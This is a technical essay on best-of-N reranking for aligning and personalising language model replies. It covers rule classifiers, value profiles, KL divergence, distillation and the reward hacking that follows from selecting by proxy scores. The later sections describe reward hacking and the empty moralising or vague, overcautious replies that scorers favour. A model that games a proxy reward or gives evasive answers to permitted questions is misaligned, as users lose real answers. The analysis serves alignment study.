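This matters more if the list grows. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reports that DeepMind's Geoffrey Irving wanted to scale Sparrow to many more rules and expected them to form a hierarchy, with detailed rules under general ones. With 100 equally weighted rules, a score of 0.1 on one of them would lower the total by only about 2%. An outside critic in the same article objected that a written rule may be right in most cases but miss rare and sensitive ones. More detailed rules would help, but would further dilute each rule's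 effect on the total.

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, compared with 20% for Chinchilla when it was given a prompt describing how a good assistant behaves. DeepMind rounded this difference up to "roughly 3x more often" in its announcement, which SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes. Annotators judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by evidence, compared with 61% for the prompted Chinchilla. They also preferred Sparrow's replies more often.

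None of these gaps shows the effect of reranking alone, because DeepMind had also trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the preference model and the rule classifier. The drop from 20% to 8% therefore comes from using the same scorers both to train the model and to choose among its outputs.

Sparrow reinforced gender stereotypes about occupations slightly more than Chinchilla did, despite the rule against stereotypes. On the Winogender test, where 1 means that every reply reinforces a stereotype and −1 means that every reply challenges one, Sparrow scored 0.10 and Chinchilla 0.06. A rule classifier is poorly suited to catching this kind of bias because it checks one reply at a time. A habit of assuming that nurses are women shows up only across many replies, each of which may look harmless.

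### One target for everyone, or one each

LaMDA and Sparrow applied the same standards to every user. For taste and disputed values, this can produce a compromise that nobody asked for. In the short story example, suppose half of the users want blunt criticism, with targets of 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, and the other half want gentleness, with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. Candidate E is best for the first group and B is best for the second, but C is closest to the average target of 0.7 for honesty and 0.55 for kindness.

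Best-of-N can give each user a separate target with almost no extra work. The program scores the pool once and calculates a new distance for each profile, without retraining the base model or the classifiers. A developer could also describe the profile in the prompt.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches. Part of its data came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which pairs morally loaded questions from Reddit with chatbot responses. One question asks whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or to burn all bridges. Three annotators each wrote a rule of thumb relevant to the response, such as "It is good to break up amicably", and recorded whether the response agreed with the rule and which moral foundations the rule involved. The dataset includes liberty as a sixth foundation.

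The researchers converted these notes into a score for each foundation. An annotator's rule contributed +1 if the response agreed with it, −1 if the response disagreed, and 0 if the rule didn't involve that foundation. The researchers then added the three contributions and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1.

Their method, comparative regression, works on one attribute at a time. A language model receives a definition of the attribute, five similar questions with scored responses, and the new question with all its responses together. It writes out its reasoning and scores each response. Once the model has done this for every attribute, the program calculates the Euclidean distance between each response's scores and the target profile, and picks the closest response. In the more accurate version, the program averages five sets of scores.

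Adams and colleagues ran the same tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A choice counted as correct if the chosen response had the ratings closest to the target. With two responses to choose from, random guessing is right half the time.

| Dataset | Language model | Profile described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
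|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression scored highest in every comparison, but its 59% on moral profiles is not much better than guessing. The larger model gained more than nine points on HelpSteer2 and less than one on the moral data, which suggests that the labels may be part of the problem. If one annotator's rule counts in favor of care and another's counts against it, the two cancel, and the response gets 0.5, the same score as a response unrelated to care. Adams and colleagues present this cancelling as a way to make labels more reliable, but it also hides the moral disagreement that the method is meant to respect.

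The distance rule did have a clear advantage when targets were low. Language models choosing without a profile tended to pick responses that scored high on the attributes, and reward models did so even more. When the target was low on every attribute, describing it in the prompt worked poorly. Comparative regression was about as accurate for low targets as for high ones because it calculated the final choice instead of leaving it to the model. It was slower because it needed a separate prompt for every attribute, but the program could store the scores and reuse them for any of the 117,649 moral profiles the label scale allows.

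The candidates in the experiment were responses already in the datasets. Eight samples from one model would probably be more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

A fixed target also applies when an attribute is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a user whose profile sets loyalty to the maximum wants advice on a diet. A sensible answer has nothing to do with loyalty and scores 0.5. An answer that brings in the user's duty to eat what the family eats scores higher, so it is closer to the profile. Adams and colleagues suggest weighting each attribute by its importance or relevance, but they didn't test this.

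### A toxicity profile from past ratings

Few users will want to write down numbers for their values, so a developer might infer a profile from replies they have already rated. Slanina (2026), in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, tried this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. (It is unrelated to the training method of the same name.)

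An automated detector scored each reply for six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. If a user gave reply $p$ the rating $R_p$, the user's dislike of it is $d_p = 1 - R_p/100$. The profile value for attribute $c$ is the average of the detector's scores $T_c(p)$, weighted by dislike:

$$w_c = \frac{\sum_p d_p\, T_c(p)}{\sum_p d_p}$$

Suppose a user rates a reply with an insult score of 0.4 at 20 and a reply with an insult score of 0.1 at 90. The user's profile value for insults is then 0.37. With the ratings reversed, it would be 0.13. Slanina reads a high value as a sign that the user is sensitive to insults.

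The next step converts each value into a percentile $q_c$ among 1,326 participants. For a candidate whose toxicity percentile is $x_c$, the simplest scorer computes

$$D = \sum_c q_c\,\big|x_c - (100 - q_c)\big|$$

and the program returns the candidate with the smallest $D$. If a user is at the 90th percentile for insults and the 10th for profanity, the target is the 10th percentile for insults and the 90th for profanity, and insults have nine times the weight.

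Slanina took 200 prompts written by PRISM participants, a quarter of them about violence, threats or self-harm and another quarter entirely harmless. Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight candidates for each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. Four runs with different random seeds gave 800 choices per scorer. The scorers were the weighted distance, a second distance measure that corrects for overlap between the six attributes, and two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the profile and ranked all eight candidates.

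For each prompt, the data recorded which reply the participant preferred in the original conversation. The error is the average difference across the six toxicity scores between that reply and the chosen candidate. A single reply from the base model had an error of 0.0198.

| Scorer | Error with the user's own profile | Error with the average profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0142 | 0.0144 |
| Weighted distance | 0.0143 | 0.0135 |
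| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0145 | 0.0151 |
| Overlap-corrected distance | 0.0152 | 0.0175 |

With the users' own profiles, the error fell by 23–28%, and the differences among the top three scorers could easily be due to chance. Each judge took about 30 seconds and cost two to three cents per choice. The distance measures took less than a second and needed no paid service. Slanina concludes that a simple distance measure is the sensible default.

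The tie partly reflects how the test is scored. It compares replies only by six toxicity numbers, which are the only inputs to the distance measures. A judge reads the whole text, but nothing else it finds there counts in this test.

All four scorers also fell far short of an ideal selector, which would have had an error of 0.0055 with the same candidates. As the pool grew from two candidates to eight, the ideal error fell steeply but the actual errors hardly changed, so adding candidates did not make up for a weak selection signal.

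### How personal the improvement was

The second column of the table weakens the claim that the program was personalising. With the weighted distance, the population's average profile gave a slightly lower error than the users' own. Giving each user a randomly chosen stranger's profile made almost no difference, with an average error of 0.0144 against 0.0143. The program could therefore have achieved nearly all of its improvement without using individual users' profiles. The two judges and the other distance measure did better with the user's own profile than with the average one, but a stranger's profile worked just as well for that distance measure. The thesis has no comparison with strangers' profiles for the judges.

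Slanina argues that average error is too coarse to show a personal effect and proposes a boundary-violation rate. This rate measures how often the chosen reply is more toxic than the one the user preferred, using only the attributes for which the user's sensitivity is above the median. With the weighted distance, the rate was 0.412 for users' own profiles, 0.428 for the average profile and 0.445 for strangers' profiles. The gap between 0.412 and 0.445 is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0003$). The evidence was weaker for the other distance measure ($p = 0.07$), and the judges showed no such effect.

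The gap is small, and some of it would appear even if the profiles contained no information about people's preferences. The user's own profile determines both which attributes the rate counts and which attributes the program tries to make less toxic. With a stranger's profile, the program targets other attributes. The rate therefore shows that the program follows the profile it receives, which is a weaker finding than that the profile describes the person.

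In another test, replacing the personal weights with equal ones raised the error of the weighted distance from 0.0143 to 0.0158. Using a stranger's weights and targets raised it only to 0.0144, so unequal weights seem to help even when they are someone else's.

The profile formula may explain why the personal signal is so weak. If every reply a user saw had an insult score of 0.4, the profile value would be 0.4 regardless of the user's ratings. Slanina acknowledges that the values mostly reflect how much toxic content people saw. Two checks did find that the values also reflect some sensitivity to toxicity. For example, users with higher values tended to choose the less toxic of the replies offered, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.31 in size.

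The formula also gives a low value to a user who has seen few insults. The program then sets a permissive target for insults, even though the user may be inexperienced rather than tolerant. Slanina recommends asking users directly about their standards. The study by Epstein and colleagues offers some support for that, since the model that used a person's own answers predicted that person's ratings best.

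### Replies that are too clean

All four scorers chose replies that were less toxic, on average, than the ones the users had preferred. One user asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour. The user preferred a reply that addressed the supporters' arguments directly and had a toxicity score of 0.24. The weighted distance chose a vague reply that scored 0.02. Another user asked whether Joe Biden was more racist than Donald Trump and preferred a direct comparison, which scored 0.34. Claude chose a reply that was about as direct and scored 0.32. GPT-5.4 chose one that turned to listing policy achievements and scored 0.10.

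GPT-5.4 still had the lowest average error of the four. Most preferred replies had low toxicity, so a cautious scorer was usually close to them. Average error therefore hides cases where a user wanted a frank answer to a difficult question.

The measure sometimes counted a worse answer as an improvement. To the question "how many would you kill?", the base model's single reply was that killing even one person is always wrong. The detector scored this reply 0.33 for toxicity, presumably because of the word "killing". Ranking by weighted distance selected "I love everything about humanity", which hardly answers the question but scored 0.04, much closer to the preferred reply's 0.02.

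Selection can pass over correct answers in the same way. Asked how many stars are on the American flag, the base model produced candidates that said 50, 51 and 13, all with toxicity near zero. The distance measures chose 51 and 13, while both judges chose 50. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the distance measures chose a correct answer 56–57% of the time, compared with 58% for a random candidate, so selecting by distance reduced accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from sampling at a high temperature, since a single greedy answer was right 65% of the time. The judges' choices were right 62% and 68% of the time because the judges did not fully follow their instructions to consider only toxicity.

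A toxicity profile leaves out everything else that made a reply the preferred one, including whether it was true. Adding attributes brings back the problem of how to trade them off, and the result depends on the distance formula. Suppose the target is 1 for both honesty and kindness. One candidate scores 1.0 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness, and another scores 0.65 on both. Adding up the gaps, as the weighted distance does, gives 0.6 and 0.7, so the fully honest reply wins. Euclidean distance gives 0.6 and 0.49, so the compromise wins, because squaring penalizes one large gap more than two medium ones. A developer who picks one formula over the other is also choosing how to resolve conflicts between values, perhaps without noticing.

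### Entrenchment, and who sets the target

Slanina warns that a system that shows people content matching their stated standards can entrench those standards and narrow the range of viewpoints they encounter. The thesis didn't test this, since each participant's profile stayed fixed and nobody used the system over time.

Best-of-N could make such narrowing severe. Suppose a base model takes one side of a disputed question in 70% of its replies and the other side in 30%. A user who gets single draws will see both. If the program draws eight candidates and a perfect scorer prefers the majority side, the user sees the minority side only when all eight candidates take it, which happens about once in 15,000 prompts. A user whose scorer prefers the minority side still sees the majority side on about 6% of prompts. Real scorers are far less accurate, and their mistakes would show users the other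 side more often.

The long-term effect also depends on how the profile is updated. Under Slanina's formula, a sensitive user would receive milder replies, which would lower the average toxicity of everything that user had seen. The profile value would then fall, and the program would start to aim for more toxic replies. Asking users directly would avoid this drift but would not address entrenchment.

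Slanina warns that a toxicity detector's mistakes on minority dialects and words for social groups can pull the profiles of people with unusual standards toward the population average. Average error didn't clearly rise for any ethnic group in the study, but the 800 records included only 36 to 58 from each group other than white participants, too few to rule out harm.

Someone also has to decide what a profile can contain. Google derived LaMDA's safety objectives from its own principles, and DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules. In the TU Delft system, the targets came from users' ratings, but the six attributes came from a commercial toxicity detector. A user who doesn't mind swearing but hates condescension could express only the first preference. The profile is also sensitive information, and Slanina argues that a deployed system would have to let people inspect and delete theirs.

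The same arithmetic works for any target, including a harmful one. In the prompt that Adams and colleagues used to score care, a low score means the response demonstrates harm, so a profile with a low target for care steers selection toward harmful responses. Both they and Slanina warn of malicious use. An operator could, for instance, raise the toxicity of replies to the people most sensitive to it.

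Developers can limit this by applying shared thresholds first and personal targets second. In the short story example, a user who wants only praise might set honesty at 0.1 and kindness at 1, and ranking by plain distance would select A, the flattering lie. With a minimum honesty score of 0.5, the program would return B instead, which is still gentle but overrules the user's request for flattery. Personal targets then accommodate users' differences only among replies that meet the threshold, and users who disagree with the threshold itself have to raise that with the operator.

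## How selection changes outputs, compared with prompting and training

Prompting, training and best-of-N all change which replies are likely to reach the user. For best-of-N, a few formulas give the size of this change, whatever property the score measures, and show how selection differs from prompting and training.

### The distribution of selected replies

Suppose that no two replies to a prompt have the same score, and that no single reply is likely enough to turn up twice in the pool. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes reply $y$, and let $F(y)$ be the share of the base model's replies that score lower. The program returns $y$ if one draw produces it and the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which they do with probability $F(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the one that produces it, so

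$$\pi_N(y) = \pi_0(y)\cdot N\,F(y)^{N-1}$$

The factor $N F^{N-1}$ is how many times more likely a reply becomes.

| Reply's rank by score | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 1.98 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 34 |
| Very top | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 |

With eight draws, every reply below about the 74th percentile becomes rarer. With 64, so does every reply below the 94th.

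Best-of-$N$ selection can make a given kind of answer at most $N$ times as frequent. If the base model gives that kind of answer once in 10,000 replies, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in 10,000, however high it scores. A prompt that asks for that kind of answer can increase its frequency by more than a factor of $N$.

### Measuring the shift

Researchers usually summarise the change as a KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected replies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The logarithm of the factor is $\log N + (N-1)\log F$, and for the best of $N$ draws $\log F$ averages $-1/N$. The divergence is therefore

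$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.19 nats for $N = 2$, 1.20 for $N = 8$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 3.17 for $N = 64$. Once $N$ is large, each doubling of $N$ adds about 0.69 nats. Developers like to keep the figure low because a small shift suggests that the base model's other abilities are intact.

The KL formula doesn't depend on the scorer. At N = 16, selection moves the output by 1.84 nats whether the scorer ranks replies by honesty, dishonesty or alphabetical order. KL therefore measures how far selection moves the output, but not whether it moves toward the target value.

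Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the pool is unlikely to contain the same text twice. If no reply has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is about 0.005 nats for N = 16 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000. Short factual answers break this condition. When a Gemma model answered prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already well above the best available estimate at about 20 draws. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-N moves the output.

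KL also compares exact texts rather than meanings. If all 16 candidates are rewordings of one polite evasion, choosing the best-worded one can increase KL by as much as 1.84 nats without changing the substance of the reply.

### When the classifier only says yes or no

A yes-or-no classifier produces ties, so the first formula no longer applies. Suppose the classifier accepts a share $s$ of the base model's replies. The program returns a random accepted candidate, or any candidate at random if the classifier accepts none. The returned reply is an accepted one with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Once this probability is close to 1, further draws change almost nothing. Each reply the classifier accepts is then about $1/s$ times as likely as under the base model, and the KL divergence levels off at $\log(1/s)$.

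In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, half of the outputs are acceptable, so the shift never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The harmlessness classifier in the earlier example accepted 86% of replies to the ordinary prompt and 14% of replies to the hard one.

| N | Score without ties | Yes/no, ordinary prompt | Yes/no, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
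| 16 | 1.84 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.15 | 1.97 |
| Limit | none | 0.15 | 1.97 |

The yes-or-no classifier changes the output a lot only when it rejects most of the base model's replies. A score without ties changes the output just as much on the ordinary prompt, even though 95% of the replies there were already harmless. Most of that change must come from differences among harmless replies, such as length or tone.

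Drawing replies until one clears a threshold has a similar effect to best-of-N. If one reply in eight clears it, the program makes eight draws on average, and the output's KL divergence from the base model is $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats. The result then scores higher than a random reply from the base model 93.75% of the time. Best-of-15 has the same win rate with a KL divergence of only 1.77 nats, but it needs nearly twice as many draws. Beirami and colleagues say that best-of-N gives more reward for a given KL divergence, while the threshold method gives more for a given amount of computation.

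### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback aims for a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. The distribution that solves this problem exactly is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

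Researchers call this distribution exponentially tilted because each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's probability by the same factor. At $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a reply's probability relative to its rival's by 7.4.

Best-of-N also multiplies the base probability by a factor that rises with the score, but this factor depends only on the reply's rank. Suppose three equally likely replies score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tilted distribution gives the first two 52.5% and 47.5%, while best-of-8 returns the first 96% of the time. If the 0.01 gap is just classifier noise, best-of-N still treats it almost like a real difference.

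Best-of-N uses only the ranks of the scores, which makes it safer when a score is far too high. Suppose the base model writes a certain reply once in a million draws, and a flaw in the reward model scores it 20 points above every other reply. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution returns that reply 99.8% of the time, whereas best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million. Training might never sample such a rare reply, but the objective heavily favours it.

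Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND* that best-of-N is exactly the tilted distribution for a reward of $\log F$ and a penalty of $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, because $F^{N-1} = \exp((N-1)\log F)$. Choosing N is therefore equivalent to choosing the strength of the penalty. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad replies more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9 points, while moving from the median to the top raises it by 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-N more robust to reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning.

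How close best-of-N comes to the ideal depends on the goal. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) find the distribution that wins the most comparisons against the base model at a given KL divergence. This distribution tilts by $F$ itself, and best-of-N is almost as good. By their formulas, best-of-8 wins 88.9% of comparisons, and the maximum at the same KL divergence is 89.0%. These figures assume that the higher-scoring output always wins.

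The gap can be larger if the goal is a high average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with only three possible outputs, where plain best-of-N falls short of the best trade-off until it makes about 50 draws. A variant that picks randomly among the candidates, favouring high scores, comes much closer.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that if scores roughly follow bell curves, best-of-N approximates a tilted distribution whose $\beta$ shrinks as N grows. Increasing N therefore keeps moving the target distribution toward higher scores, rather than sampling a fixed target more accurately. This is harmful if the highest scores are wrong.

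### Why a perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

A perfectly accurate reward model puts every pair of replies in the right order. Best-of-N needs nothing more, because the candidate with the highest score is then the best one in the pool. Training is different, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples replies from the model and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The size of each change depends on the gaps between scores. If three correctly ranked replies score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, best-of-3 picks the best one, but training barely changes the model. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000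 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with an existing reward model standing in for the true value. One of the reward models they trained with kept the true ranking but gave scores that were closer together. It raised the true value more slowly than less accurate reward models, which ordered only 59–66% of pairs of the model's own replies correctly. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of these less accurate models raised the true value more than training directly on the true value did. With enough training this advantage disappeared, because the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

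A scorer that trains a model badly may therefore rerank very well, and accuracy tests are a better guide to reranking than to training. But the test pairs must resemble the candidates. One reward model in the study was right on 76% of pairs from a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the language model.

In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues mathematically compare fine-tuning on good examples with training a reward model for best-of-N, using a toy task of writing strings of bits. Fine-tuning does better if the learner can represent a perfect solution, because long replies slow its learning less. Otherwise, the result depends on how that assumption fails. The toy task is very different from steering language models toward contested values, so these results settle little about that use.

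### Training a model to imitate its own selections

Distillation moves the work of selection into training, so that the model learns to write in one attempt what best-of-N would have selected.

The simplest way to train a model to imitate best-of-N is to fine-tune it on the winning candidates, as some laboratories do. This teaches the model to cover everything that best-of-N might return, but it can leave too much probability on replies that best-of-N would rarely choose. A second way is to penalise the model for writing such replies, which can narrow its output to a small set of safe ones. Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, combines the two. In a test on news summaries, an equal mix came close to the best-of-N distribution, both in covering its replies and in avoiding those it would rarely choose, and raised the reward about as much as the penalty alone did.

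With a large N, the training itself would take a lot of compute. BOND avoids this by repeating best-of-2. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4, and ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. In the practical version, each training step draws one reply from the current model and two from an older version that slowly catches up with it. The model learns to imitate the better of the older version's two replies, and gets a penalty if its own reply scores below both. On Gemma 7B, this gave more reward for a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at any of four penalty strengths. Google DeepMind used the method to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

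Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains a model using both the best and worst candidates. With pools of eight and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, it reached higher win rates than other training methods that changed the length of replies by a similar amount. They measured side effects here by length, but a model could change in other ways without changing the length of its replies.

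Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) ran the test closest to value-based selection in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward and trained a model to imitate best-of-N in writing positive film reviews. The trained model was not quite as good as best-of-N itself, but it achieved one of the best combinations of reward and KL divergence more often than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

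A distilled model needs one draw per prompt instead of N, but its developer gives up some control. With best-of-N, a developer can change the target value by replacing only the scorer, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, whereas a distilled model has to be retrained. A distilled model also sends its only draft without the scoring that best-of-N does first, and on unfamiliar prompts it may not have learned which replies the classifier would score highest. If the classifier was biased toward long replies, the distilled model probably is too.

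The two methods also work together. Best-of-4 applied to a perfect copy of best-of-16 would be equivalent to best-of-64.

### Steering toward a person's values

For a developer with a particular value in mind, the main alternatives differ in what they require.

| Method | Access needed | To target a new value | Extra work per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text interface | New instructions | A longer prompt |
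| Best-of-N | Text interface | A new scorer or scoring instructions | N − 1 more replies and N scorings |
| Activation steering | Model internals | New contrasting examples | Very little |
| Fine-tuning or distillation | Weights, or a tuning service | New data and training | None |

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it generates text. A developer collects pairs of texts, one expressing a value such as benevolence and one not, and records the model's activations on each. The average difference between the paired activations gives a direction, which the program adds to the activations during generation.

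Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning. They used 152 real people's answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values, and invented requests for advice in which two values conflict. For each request, a classifier scored each value's relevance, and the program multiplied that score by the value's importance to the user. The two values with the highest products became the targets.

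The targeted prompt named those two values, along with any relevant ones that the user cared little about. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained a separate small add-on to the weights for each value, using pairs of better and worse examples. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each reply from Llama-3.1-8B expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the user's own. GPT-4o scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

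| Method | Match with user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| User's demographics in the prompt | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 0.52 | 3.4 |

The targeted prompt did about as well as fine-tuning, with slightly better reasoning, and clearly beat the prompt with all 19 values. This is useful for reranking because a program could likewise weight its scores by relevance, as Adams and colleagues suggested.

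People noticed a smaller difference than one might expect from the correlations. In a check with 51 participants, the targeted prompt raised ratings of the chosen values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Human raters also scored the reasoning in replies that combined fine-tuning and prompting higher than GPT-4o did, at 3.9 compared with 3.4.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test reranking. One way to test it would be to draw eight replies with the targeted prompt and return the one that a rater judges the best match for the user's profile. A different rater would need to do the final evaluation, because otherwise the measured match would improve even where the first rater was wrong.

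All the methods worked least well for self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. The researchers suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. Plain reranking would probably do no better, since it can make a rare kind of reply at most N times as frequent. A developer would do better to use a prompt to make such replies more common, then select among them.

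Whether steering beats prompting seems to depend on the model. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steered a model toward six relevant values in turn and had a second model summarise the results. When Llama 2 7B wrote the summary, steering covered 36% of the values at stake in a health dilemma, compared with 23% for a method that prompted the model to play different personas. With Qwen2.5-7B, steering covered 37% and persona prompting 44%.

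Best-of-N has an advantage when the target is simply more of a value, because it only has to rank replies correctly. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several language models judged how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. When the models rated texts directly, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value 48% of the time. Scores built from comparisons between texts reduced this to 29%, and agreed with human annotators on the order of two texts 84% of the time, compared with 77% for direct ratings. Matching a numerical profile is harder, because the program must measure how strongly a reply expresses the value, not just rank it against others.

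### Comparisons at equal compute

Comparisons between selection and training often ignore computation. WebGPT's best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, but it wrote 64 answers to each question.

Faria and Smith plotted error rates against the computation used at answer time. They applied best-of-N and several kinds of voting to Tülu 3, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and compared these with majority voting on a version of the model trained further on human preferences. They also tested their own method, QAlign, which repeatedly rewrites the end of a reply from a random point and tends to keep changes that raise the reward. Given enough steps, it samples from the tilted distribution. QAlign had the lowest error across five benchmarks, while best-of-N got worse when it used too much computation.

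The plot leaves out the computation used for preference training, about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ for a 500-token reply. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra replies per prompt, so by a rough calculation, its extra computation equals that of the training after about 150,000 prompts, or about 70,000 if the scorer is as large as the model. A busy chatbot would pass either figure quickly, but a researcher trying 20 different values on 1,000 prompts each would use far less computation by reranking than by training 20 models.

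Four of the five benchmarks tested mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The fifth, TruthfulQA, is relevant to honesty but has reference answers. Neither Faria and Smith nor Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared reranking with a well-chosen prompt for a moral value, the comparison that a developer without access to the weights most needs. A fair test would compare best-of-16 with a single prompted reply, and then with 16 prompted replies ranked by the same scorer, to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of selection.

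## How selecting for a score leads to reward hacking

Suppose 1% of a base model's replies to a prompt are empty moralising, and the classifier scores these above all other replies but ranks the others perfectly. Best-of-N then returns a moralising reply whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. Suppose also that moralising replies have a true value of 0, and that the true values of the other replies are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

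| N | Chance of returning moralising | Average percentile by score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50th | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8% | 89th | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 98th | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | over 99th | 0.08 |

Reward hacking occurs when selection raises the proxy score while the true value stalls or falls. Despite the name, no part of this program is trying to cheat. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation more strictly, requiring the true value to fall.

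The true value peaks at nine or ten draws. If a share $q$ of replies exploits the classifier in this way, the peak comes at about $1/\sqrt{q}$ draws, so an exploit that appears once in 10,000 replies puts the peak at about 100 draws. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the flaw, because the classifier misorders two replies only when exactly one of them is moralising, and so it gets 98% of random pairs right.

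### Noise alone only inflates the score

Ordinary noise behaves differently. The winner of a large pool is partly good and partly lucky, so its score overstates its value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out by how much. If the true value $v$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, a reply with score $s$ has an expected true value of

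$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\; s$$

When the true value and the scoring error have equal variances, half of the top-scoring reply's lead over the average reflects true value. Measured in standard deviations of the true value, the top-scoring reply in a pool of eight has a score about 2.0 above average and a true value 1.0 above. In a pool of 64, its score is 3.3 above average and its true value is 1.7 above. A larger pool widens the gap between score and true value but still gives a better reply.

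The true value falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring replies than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues note that this can happen if longer answers were always better in the training data. A reward model may then learn that length is good without limit, and selection favours answers far longer than any the model was trained on. A related problem arises when length and quality merely share a cause. Being informative tends to make an answer both longer and better, but the longest answer may be long for some other reason.

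### The gold-model experiments

Measuring the fall with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies by proxy score and checked the gold score of each selected reply.

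For best-of-N, the average gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

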